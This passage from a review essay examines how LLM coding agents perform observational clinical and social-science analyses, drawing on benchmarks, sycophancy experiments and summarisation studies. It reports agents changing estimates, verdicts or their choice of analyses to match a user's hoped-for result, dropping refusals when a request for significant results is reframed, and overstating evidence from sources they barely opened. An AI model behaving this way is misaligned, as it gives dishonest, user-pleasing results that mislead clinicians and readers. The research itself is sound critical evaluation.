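| Conclusion | The text explained a reversed result as a paradox | Ask a clinician whether the direction makes sense |

The list describes what went wrong in these runs, and three of its 11 patterns came from one bad run. Some of the remedies are also doubtful. Wu and colleagues recommend giving a reason for each exclusion in the plan, but their own plan did that and the agent still included the injections. They also recommend reading the formula, which is the only part of this advice that would have caught the error.

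Wu and colleagues argue that checking the code line by line cancels much of the time saved. Experienced data scientists can check quickly and may still benefit, while novices can't check at all and face most of the risk. The argument is reasonable, but they did not time anyone. They also had a correct answer to compare with. Without one, a count of 5,794 eyes looks as plausible as 5,978, so a real reviewer would have to find the inequality in the code.

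Some checks take little expertise. A clinician can ask for the number of patients before and after every exclusion and question a result that makes no medical sense. Developers can also limit what the agent can do. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the true effect in nine of ten simulated datasets when it worked from a fixed plan with supporting software.

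### Problems with the reference analysis

Wu and colleagues treated the published analysis as correct, but later tests showed that it violated an assumption of basic Cox regression, that hazard ratios stay constant throughout follow-up. Several variables failed this assumption, including starting vision, the variable behind the 1.434. The original code also treated two eyes from the same patient as unrelated, which usually makes results look more precise than they are.

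A run could therefore match the reference perfectly and still be a poor analysis. The agent mostly reproduced these weaknesses. It mentioned the constant-ratio assumption in only one of the original runs and tested it in none. When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostic tests, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. They describe these in the results section as tests for variables that overlap too much, but in the discussion as tests of the constant-ratio assumption. Either way, the agent could run a standard test but did so only when asked.

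The paper has other inconsistencies. According to the text, every completed run with a full plan matched the reference cohort, but the table includes one that didn't, with 5,809 eyes. A footnote lists the number of injections as a required variable, although the plan excluded it. These errors don't undermine the main findings.

The reviewers also read the code closely only when a run's numbers differed from the reference. They could have missed mistakes that left the numbers unchanged, so the true error rate may be higher.

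However, the agent could recall the published results. When asked without being given any files, it gave the correct cohort size of 5,978, possibly with help from a web search. It still reported 5,794 in its own analyses, which is good evidence that it was running code and not reciting the published figure. But its choice of methods may have benefited from that knowledge, and the data had already been cleaned. Because the study used one dataset and one model, it can identify kinds of error but not measure how common they are.

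### Rebuilding published studies

Benchmarks with many studies give a better idea of how often agents fail. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026) asked agents to test 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences on new data. Human teams had already done this, and 20 of the claims met criteria the teams had fixed in advance. An agent that always agreed with the published paper would therefore be right only about half the time.

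The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or o3. They could design and run the analyses effectively but struggled to find suitable new data. Translating existing code into Python reduced crashes but could produce incorrect output, much like the Cowork run with too many rows.

*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on records from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients at a Boston hospital. Each of its 126 tasks concerns a specific patient, sometimes compared with a group of others, and may combine laboratory results, notes and scans from several admissions. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol with the coding tool Codex, ran its analysis successfully 86.4% of the time, but it reached the right answer only 54.0% of the time and passed every check on its method only 29.4% of the time.

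Of its 68 right answers, 31 came from analyses that failed at least one check. Some of those failures may involve only format, because the checks also cover the files the agent must submit. But the weaker agents most often failed because they linked evidence to the wrong hospital stay or patient episode, which can ruin a clinical study. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, so the percentages are probably lower than for ordinary research.

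In *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task closer to a clinical researcher's work. The agents received the methods of 162 published observational studies and access to MIMIC-IV, the database the studies had used. An agent succeeded if it answered every multiple-choice question about the results correctly and its statistical results agreed with the published ones. Effects had to match in direction and in whether they were statistically significant. The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded 39.9% of the time.

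The software around the model also affected performance. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 30.9% of tasks with one set of tools but only 1.2% with another, where it often stopped for confirmation after its first answer. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its tools together, and may not apply to the version a clinician uses.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-5 check up to 100 patients from each cohort against the study's eligibility rules. They rejected a cohort only if more than 80% of those patients were ineligible. Even with this lenient limit, most agents' success rates fell by two or three percentage points, so some apparent successes had come from studies of mostly ineligible patients. Occasionally the mismatch arose because the published rules were ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether one study's "patients with malignant tumors" included people who had already had radical treatment.

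Before analysing anything, researchers have to build their variables from raw records. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 of these variables, such as kidney function at baseline or the time of a suspected infection. GPT-5.5 matched 76.7% of the reference values on average, and 87.6% when it also received written guidance reviewed by two clinicians. Most of the benefit seemed to come from stating the clinical rules completely, whatever the format.

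Few runs passed every strict check, with or without guidance. GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini together passed in 25 of 280 runs with guidance and 13 of 280 without. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the model in the eye study) together passed in 37 of 280 runs with guidance and 25 of 280 without.

The guidance barely changed which rows the agents returned, whereas the full plan in the eye study corrected most of the cohorts. A likely reason is that the agents in *M4Bench* already returned nearly all the right rows on most tasks. The reference answers also have known flaws, such as a severity score that counts an organ with missing data as healthy. Ill and colleagues recommend settling units, time windows and missing-data rules before coding, and checking cohort size, duplicates and boundary cases afterwards.

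*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that agents could reliably recover a study's main conclusions from its methods section but needed the original code to match its estimates exactly. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), just over 40% of the coefficients the strongest models produced matched the originals exactly after rounding. Agents can reproduce a large share of published findings when they have the code and data, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), but a clinician starting a new study has no such code to give them.

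### The strongest models of late 2026

Newer models do much better on some of this work. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) uses 25 biomedical studies first published between July and September 2026, after the models' knowledge cut-off dates as stated by their developers. The agent receives a neutral question and the name of a public data source, and must find the data, define the population and choose the analysis. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each passed 94.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93.3%.

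This is much higher than 39.9%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer benchmark uses different data, fewer studies and different scoring. A task passes if the main estimate falls within the paper's 95% confidence interval. For findings reported only as associations, the direction and statistical significance must match. Imprecise studies have wide intervals, so their estimates are easier to match.

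Models can also guess well. Without any data, the eight models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks. In a separate check, GPT-6 Sol received only the research questions from 2,131 new papers. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it matched the direction and significance of 83% of those that were not null. A good guess may therefore pass a benchmark that scores only direction and significance.

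These scores have the same weakness as the comparisons against expert protocols, because an agent could pass despite copying a study's immortal time, or fail because it moved time zero to the right place. The questions are also neutral, so they don't test how an agent handles the pressure it might get from a clinician hoping for a particular result.

Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *NIBench*, looked at what agents conclude from their own results. They first gave agents 56 brain-imaging tasks with and without step-by-step instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.994 out of 1 with the instructions and 0.949 without. Among open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers to keep patient data private, the best score fell from 0.845 to 0.658. The leading commercial models now seem to need much less step-by-step guidance.

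Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra then judged 36 claims from three published Alzheimer's studies, using raw tables on 5,029 participants. They had to choose the participants, measurements and analysis, and decide whether each claim was supported, contradicted or undetermined. Each model judged every claim three times, for a total of 108 judgements per model.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
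| Agreed with experts, without data | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| Agreed with experts, with data | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Too certain | 18 judgements | 7 judgements |
| Too cautious | 11 judgements | 22 judgements |

The code reproduced the reported numbers in all 18 runs and passed every check for processing errors, but more than a quarter of the conclusions differed from the experts'. Neither model confused supported claims with contradicted ones, so all the disagreements were about whether the evidence was strong enough. Experts could reasonably disagree about some of these too, and 36 claims from three studies is a small sample.

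One claim was that people with two biological signs of Alzheimer's disease were more likely to develop dementia. Six of 36 people with both signs developed dementia, compared with two of more than 340 without them. GPT-6 Astra classified the claim as undetermined in all three runs because there were few cases, even though its confidence interval excluded the possibility of no effect. The experts considered the claim supported, since it held in all 16 versions of their analysis and in 98% of random resamples of the participants.

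Opus 5.5 made the opposite mistake on another claim. The experts rated the claim undetermined because the association appeared in only 68% of their resamples, but Opus rated it supported in every run. In one run, its own resampling gave an interval consistent with no effect, but Opus gave more weight to finding statistical significance in 94% of its alternative analyses. All of those analyses used the same participants, so their agreement added little evidence.

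## Experiments on whether the user's wishes change the result

A clinician who has spent a year collecting data usually hopes for a particular answer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user appears to want, can change a study's result because most research questions allow several reasonable analyses, and these can disagree. In the steroid study, an investigator hoping for a benefit could have chosen one of the more favourable analyses and given a respectable reason for it.

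Searching for a favourable analysis used to take time and skill. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report that an agent tried about 100 versions of an analysis in roughly 15 minutes for $1.68. If a drug does nothing and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, twenty independent analyses would produce at least one false positive about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Analyses of the same patients aren't independent, so the real figure would usually be lower, but an agent can easily try far more than twenty.

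### Plain requests and stronger pressure

Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents reanalysed data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. They used eight prompts, combining two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find an effect. If they spread the sessions evenly, each combination of agent, paper and prompt had ten.

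According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents' estimates stayed stable under neutral instructions and when the user plainly asked for significant results, a request the agents refused as scientific misconduct. When the user applied stronger pressure and described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents stopped refusing and searched systematically through alternative analyses. The estimates grew most where the research design left the most choices open.

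The agents' caution depended on how the request was worded, even though the search was much the same. A clinician could make a similar request in good faith, because reporting how much a result varies between analyses is good practice. The paper becomes misleading when it includes only the most favourable analysis. The finding about flexible designs is also a concern for observational studies of treatments, where researchers choose the eligibility criteria, time zero, comparison and adjustments.

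All four papers had found little or no effect, so the experiment could only show whether agents would inflate one. A clinician who hopes that a drug is safe wants to find little or no harm, and may be pleased if the analysis misses a real one.

### Accuracy and stability in simulated hospital mergers

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested pressure in both directions on data with a known effect. They simulated five years of prices for six departments at each of 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged during that time. The mergers eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in the other three departments. The average effect across all six is about 4.2%. Because the increases built up gradually, a competent analysis that averages over the whole period after the mergers gives only about 2%.

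Fourteen models analysed the data for a user who either asked neutrally how the mergers affected prices, wanted to show that prices rose, or wanted to show that they did not. Each model answered each version of the request 30 times (15 for the Gemini models). The best models generally raised their estimates when the user wanted to show a rise and lowered them when the user wanted to show no rise. The reduction was especially large for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4.

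Allen and Peterson claim that there is a trade-off between "intelligence", meaning accuracy under the neutral question, and "integrity", meaning stability when the user wants to find no effect. To measure accuracy, they calculate the typical size of a model's errors in each department, average the six figures and put a minus sign in front. A perfect model therefore scores 0. For stability, they compare a model's average estimate under the neutral question (N) with its average when the user hopes for no rise (P):

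shift = (N − P) / N

The score is the average of this over the departments, again with the sign reversed. A score of 0 means the user's wish made no difference on average, and −1 means the estimates fell to zero. On the resulting scatterplot, the newest models are among the most accurate and the least stable.

This measure of stability is hard on models whose estimates are small. An accurate model that moves from 2% to 0.5% has a shift of 0.75, while a poor model that moves from 15% to 10% has a shift of only 0.33, though its estimate changed by more than three times as many percentage points. In three departments the true effect is zero, so the more accurate a model is there, the closer the formula comes to dividing by zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents an actual division by zero.)

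Another problem is that a program could always answer "no effect", without using the data, and still be placed in the scatterplot's corner for the best analysts. Its average error would be (8 + 10 + 7) / 6, or about 4.2 percentage points, for an accuracy score of −0.042, near the top of the plot's range of about −0.12 to −0.04. Its answers would also be perfectly stable.

A second score, which gives points for sound methods as well as correct results, provides some support for the trade-off. The best models again lost the most under pressure, but they also had the most points to lose. The pattern also appeared in a second dataset, though that was the same simulation with hospitals relabelled as shops. Fourteen models from four companies are also too few to separate the effect of ability from the effect of how each company trains its models.

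Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful analyst might present the findings charitably but should not change them. They are replying to the possible objection that a user who wants to show something is asking for an argument, and that the models supplied one. Their standard is right for research because readers of the published paper will not know what the user asked for. The experiment is good evidence that leading models of early 2026 changed their estimates to suit the user, but the evidence that more capable models are inherently more pliable is weak.

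### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also leave the estimates alone and change what it concludes from them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues separate the design layer, which includes the choice of sample, measures and statistical model, from the verdict layer, where the analyst decides whether the estimates support the hypothesis. Varied designs are useful because they show how far a result depends on the method. But the analyst needs a fixed rule for the verdict, because a wide range of estimates could otherwise be used to support whichever conclusion the analyst prefers.

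In one experiment, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 analyzed survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already studied this question with the same data and reached widely different estimates. Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three sets of instructions. The first was neutral. The second gave the agent the identity of a researcher who believes that immigration strongly reduces support. The third, a confirmatory instruction, told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

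| Instructions | Claude Code: runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex: runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Confirmatory | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed some of the agents' methods but not their average estimates, and the small rises in the table could easily be due to chance. The confirmatory instruction greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts, but the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. Codex's share rose from 23.4% to 24.7%. Someone who checked only Claude Code's estimates would have seen little sign that the user had asked for a particular answer.

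Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans specified what would count as support (for instance, that at least four of six outcomes had to be significantly negative), compared with eight under the confirmatory instruction. The number of conclusions that cited a rule set in advance fell from ten to two.

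Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. Under the confirmatory instruction, 18 runs supported it and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule supported it too. The researchers found only three runs that had weakened a criterion. Others may have started with one that was easier to meet, since the number of runs with strict counting rules like the one above fell from six to two. A rule offers little protection if an agent writes it after learning what the user wants.

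Codex responded much less, although it was also a leading model at the time. This counts against the idea that susceptibility simply rises with ability, but it doesn't show that Codex is safe under other kinds of pressure.

### A direct test on health data

Miao and colleagues studied three health questions as well as the immigration question. They used a US health survey to ask whether coffee affects health, a survey of American teenagers to ask whether social media affects mental health, and a public collection of gut samples to ask whether the balance of two groups of bacteria affects body mass index.

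Miao and colleagues gave each Claude Code agent, running Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph stating a belief that real researchers hold, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. For each of four questions, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing belief, which produced 160 reports.

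On all four questions, the agents tended to report results that matched the stated belief. Agents told that coffee is healthy reported more favourable effects than agents told that it is harmful. Agents that "believed" that social media is harmful, or that gut bacteria are important, reported larger effects than sceptical agents. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. They also found similar gaps with Codex and GPT-5.4.

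In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they saw what they had found and decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which analysis to report. On the immigration question, two agents saw nearly the same negative association. The one with anti-immigration views took it as a consistent finding, while the other suspected confounding between countries and proposed further adjustment. That suspicion was reasonable, but raising it only when the result was unwelcome introduced bias.

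Reviewers had difficulty catching this. A separate AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and the results above come from those 137. Reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training checked 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers assigned to each, and a majority passed 31. However, they saw only a summary of each reported analysis, so they could not have found a coding error or the 99 analyses that the agent had set aside. They also agreed only weakly with one another. The reviews show that many readers would find the reports acceptable, but not that the analyses were sound.

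### Why the experiments on stated beliefs disagree

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief alone changed the results on immigration, while Alizadeh and colleagues found almost no change on the same question. The studies used different models and made different comparisons. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none.

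Miao and colleagues also required the agent to choose a single analysis after seeing 100. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from a run, which can't show whether an agent would have picked the most convenient one. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, though nobody has run both procedures with the same model. It can't explain all of it, because the averages of all the analyses in Miao and colleagues' experiment also drifted apart over the ten rounds.

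*Inference after coding agents* (2026) provides further evidence of selection. Its agents reanalysed data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and employment. They chose each of several options, such as a particular measure of employment, at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result, and one of them 12.6 times as often. This behaviour varied with the model and the context.

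Across the experiments, neutral instructions were the safest of those tested, and agents rarely needed to invent numbers to please a user. The experiments differed in which step of the analysis was affected. The user's wishes changed the estimate in Asher and colleagues' experiment and in the hospital simulation, the verdict in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, and both the search and the choice of what to report in Miao and colleagues' experiment. A clinician who checks only one of these could miss a problem in another.

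### Asking for harsh criticism

Balani and Panda's own experiment suggests that a clinician who tries to correct for sycophancy by asking the model to be as critical as possible can make the problem of wrong conclusions worse. They gave a model short summaries of invented results and collected 480 interpretations, 30 for each combination of result and instruction. A second model then judged whether each interpretation reached the wrong conclusion. The table shows how often the second model judged that it had.

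| What the results showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request to look for significance | Request for harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect due to a confounder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large enough study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Under harsh criticism, the model's responses acknowledged that the numbers showed an effect but gave reasons to distrust it, such as the sample size or suspiciously similar results across tasks. A clinician relying on such responses could dismiss a real safety signal.

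The 100% in the bottom row is odd because the model did not give the user the positive finding that the request favoured. It usually declined to claim an effect and mentioned the small sample, but then described the result as a credible finding of no effect when it should have called it inconclusive. A language model judged the responses, and some of its judgements depend on fine distinctions in wording.

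The row of zeros for confounding offers limited reassurance because the model did not have to discover the confounder. The results included a check, and the apparent effect had failed it. In a real study, someone has to suspect the confounder and measure it before running such a check.

### From surveys to patient records

None of these experiments used hospital records to estimate a treatment's effect. Those using health surveys come closest, but their agents didn't have to decide when follow-up starts or why some patients received a drug. Hospital data involve more such choices, and Asher and colleagues' results suggest that more choices allow more inflation. However, a model may have information about trials of the same treatment, which could either limit the inflation or pull its estimate toward the trials' results. The models tested are also older than the strongest public models of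 December 2026.

*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) argues that language models are unsuitable for most data analysis because they are biased, variable and susceptible to manipulation. That is too broad, given how stable the agents in Asher and colleagues' experiment were under ordinary instructions. Human researchers are also a poor standard of neutrality, since those with opposing views on immigration differed more in their estimates than Miao and colleagues' agents did. But the gap in statistical significance was about nine times as large among the agents as among the humans, so a reader who looks mainly for significant results would notice the agents' bias more.

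Opposing agents began with nearly identical analyses and diverged after seeing results, which is the most encouraging finding for a clinician who wants only design advice. A model that has not seen the data can't search them for a favourable answer. But it may still be able to guess which design will please the user, because some errors bias results in a predictable direction. For example, counting follow-up from discharge instead of the first dose will usually make a drug look better.

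## How models read published studies and how far people rely on them

Before choosing a design, a clinician usually wants to know what earlier studies found, because this affects the research question, the list of confounders and the expected effect size. A language model can summarise those studies in seconds, but if it overstates their findings, the new study will be designed on wrong assumptions.

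### Summaries that go further than the study

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They tested the six newest models in March 2025. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things instead of those studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

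For example, one abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarized this as dulaglutide being an effective and safe option for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26 weeks, all of which a researcher would need to write a protocol for a similar study.

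Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of the same abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made inaccuracies more common for every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, but they did not test this explanation.

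Peters and Chin-Yee also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an event is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many.

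The test was also strict enough to fail a summary for a change of tense. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 failed because it wrote that coffee "does not" significantly increase them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A change of tense would rarely mislead someone planning a study, but a missing dose or follow-up period easily could.

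*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible reason for the broad summaries. Models gave unqualified scientific statements higher ratings than laypeople did, so they may overrate how credible such statements are.

Newer models still overstate evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. A language model compared each main conclusion with the cited documents and scored it from 1, for no overstatement, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading claim. The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. On one set of questions, 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's.

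Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summaries because it stayed closest to the original texts, but the GPT models did better in this test. The two tests measured different things, and a recommendation of one company's models may not hold for the next version or a different task.

The systems probably overstated the evidence partly because they had hardly read their sources. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced it much less.

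The questions were not specifically medical, and the scoring was rough. When a human reviewer checked a sample, only 62% of the conclusions that the model had scored 3 or more also scored 3 or more with the reviewer. Even so, a clinician can easily apply the finding by uploading the whole paper, not just its title or abstract, and asking the model to state who took part, what the researchers compared and what the study can't show.

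### Understanding a paper and judging it

In *EpiQAL*, Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can infer an epidemiological paper's conclusions from the rest of the paper. They took articles from a journal on neglected tropical diseases, removed the discussion sections and wrote 479 multiple-choice questions with one right answer each. One question was about what could be inferred about a drug's effect on macaques infected with Marburg virus.

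Of the 15 models, Mistral-7B did best, choosing exactly the right answer 81% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking did so 72% of the time, GPT-5-mini 60% and GPT-4o-mini 21%. Models did much better when the article stated the answer, with DeepSeek scoring 93% and GPT-5-mini 91% on those questions.

Mistral-7B, a small, old model, surprisingly came first, and the format probably helped it. Under the instructions, a question could have several right answers or none, and many models chose a wrong option along with the right one. With partial credit, GPT-4o-mini's score rises from 21% to 66%. Mistral-7B rarely added extra options, so its lead may reflect how many options it selects more than how well it understands epidemiology.

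The models' errors are more useful to a clinician than their rankings. Models chose wrong options based on speculation or limitations 21% of the time, and wrong options that reversed cause and effect 13% of the time. On separate questions that required several steps of inference, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini did about as well without the article as with it. When a clinician asks about a specific paper, a model may therefore give an answer that fits the topic but does not depend on what the paper reports.

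Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and Wei and colleagues did not test people on the same questions. More importantly, the right answers came from the studies' discussion sections, so a model could score full marks by agreeing with a flawed study. The test measures whether a model understands a paper, but a clinician deciding how far to believe a published association also needs to know whether the study was sound.

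In *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025) used a custom version of ChatGPT to rate the risk of bias in 36 randomised trials of public-health programmes. It ran on the GPT-4 model available in February 2024. They compared its overall ratings with those from an earlier review that some of them had conducted.

| Overall risk of bias | ChatGPT | Researchers |
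|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 8 |
| Some concerns | 21 | 19 |
| High | 5 | 9 |

ChatGPT and the researchers gave the same rating to only 17 of the 36 trials (47%), although their totals were similar. If they had assigned these ratings at random, they would have agreed about 40% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.05.

Di Pumpo and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.97 between the two sets of ratings, with no significant difference. ChatGPT was therefore about as strict as the researchers on average, but it did not necessarily find fault with the same trials. The low kappa matters more because a clinician needs to know which trials are biased.

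Di Pumpo and colleagues tested an old model on a small sample, and experts also disagree about risk of bias. They cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT and Claude rated trials with high accuracy. Observational studies are probably harder to rate than trials, because the assessor also has to judge confounding. Their own result is a good reason not to let an untested chatbot decide which studies to believe, though it doesn't show that every model is bad at rating risk of bias.

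### Causal wording and its readers

A summary can also present an association as an effect, a mistake people made long before chatbots. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* reports that 27.2% of the statements examined in diabetes guidelines did not match the strength of the causal wording in the studies they cited, often because the guideline's wording was stronger. The most common linking word was "associated" in the studies and "benefit" in the guidelines.

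In an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied causal language in 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles. These articles measured cause and outcome at a single point in time, so they could rarely show which came first. According to the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, 46% of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract. The annual share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

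Silicon Canals describes how the researchers tested whether this wording influences readers. They recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree, and each person read one of 28 real abstracts. One group read the original with its causal wording, and a second read a version that described only associations. A third group read the original with a note explaining that a cross-sectional study can't establish causality by itself. A fourth group got the note and comments, labelled as AI feedback, on the problems of interpretation. The last group reported their beliefs before and after reading an abstract.

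Readers of the original tended to agree that the study provided causal evidence. The associational version reduced this agreement (β = −0.3, 95% confidence interval −0.43 to −0.07), and so did the note (β = −0.4, −0.56 to −0.19). The researchers call these effects medium-sized, but the average answer in every group was still on the "agree" side of the scale. Causal wording therefore makes readers agree more strongly that a study provides causal evidence, but many agree even without it.

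The participants also summarised the study in their own words, and the researchers gave the same texts to GPT-4.1. The table shows how many summaries contained a causal claim.

| Text | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Associational version | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original with a note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original with a note and AI feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |

The note changed people's opinion of the evidence more than it changed their summaries, where the fall from 71.3% to 64.2% was not statistically significant. Changing the abstract itself worked better for people, whereas GPT-4.1 responded strongly to an explicit warning but usually added a causal claim to an abstract that contained none. Isch and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank people against models, because the two experiments address different questions.

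None of the participants were working social scientists, as far as the researchers know, and none were reading about a drug they might prescribe. When asked indirectly whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome, they gave similar answers whichever version they had read, which may mean that a single abstract does little to change what people already believe.

A follow-up tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 articles each. When the researchers asked for plain language or for the real-world significance of the findings, both likely requests from clinicians, every model's summaries contained unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. When the researchers asked for caution, such claims fell to an average of 5.0% of summaries, although GPT-4.1 did not improve. Giving the models the full text instead of the abstract made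 no detectable difference.

This seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy backfired. They told models to avoid inaccuracies in general, whereas the more successful instructions asked for caution or for claims that matched the evidence. That may explain the difference, though the studies also used different models and counted different errors. Asking for caution also differs from asking for harsh criticism, which led the model in Balani and Panda's experiment to dismiss clear effects.

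According to *Narrative License*, a paper from Isch's group at the University of Pennsylvania, models can change their summaries to suit the user's beliefs. A clinician who is designing a study and mentions hoping that a drug works could therefore get a more favourable account of earlier studies.

### Physicians with and without a model's help

The effect of these errors depends on what readers do with the output. Most experiments on this give physicians written cases to diagnose. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases.

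Physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 made little use of its better answers.

A later trial in Pakistan, again using six cases, had a very different result. It compared physicians who used conventional resources with physicians who could also use GPT-4o. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 60 participants enrolled between December 2024 and May 2025, and the published results cover 58. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the average score was 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. Less experienced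 physicians benefited most.

The model alone usually outscored the physicians who used it, but the physicians did better in about a third of cases, so they were evidently not just copying its answers.

All the participants had received 20 hours of training in how to use AI, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers led the trial. Because both groups were trained, the trial measures the effect of access to the model among trained physicians and cannot show whether training explains the larger benefit. Measuring the effect of training would also have required untrained physicians with the same access. Among other differences between the trials, the Pakistani physicians without a model scored far lower than their counterparts in Goh and colleagues' trial, which left much more room for improvement.

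Neither trial deliberately gave physicians wrong answers. A physician who accepts every answer will do well in such a trial if the model is usually right, so a high score doesn't show that the physician can catch errors.

### When the advice is wrong

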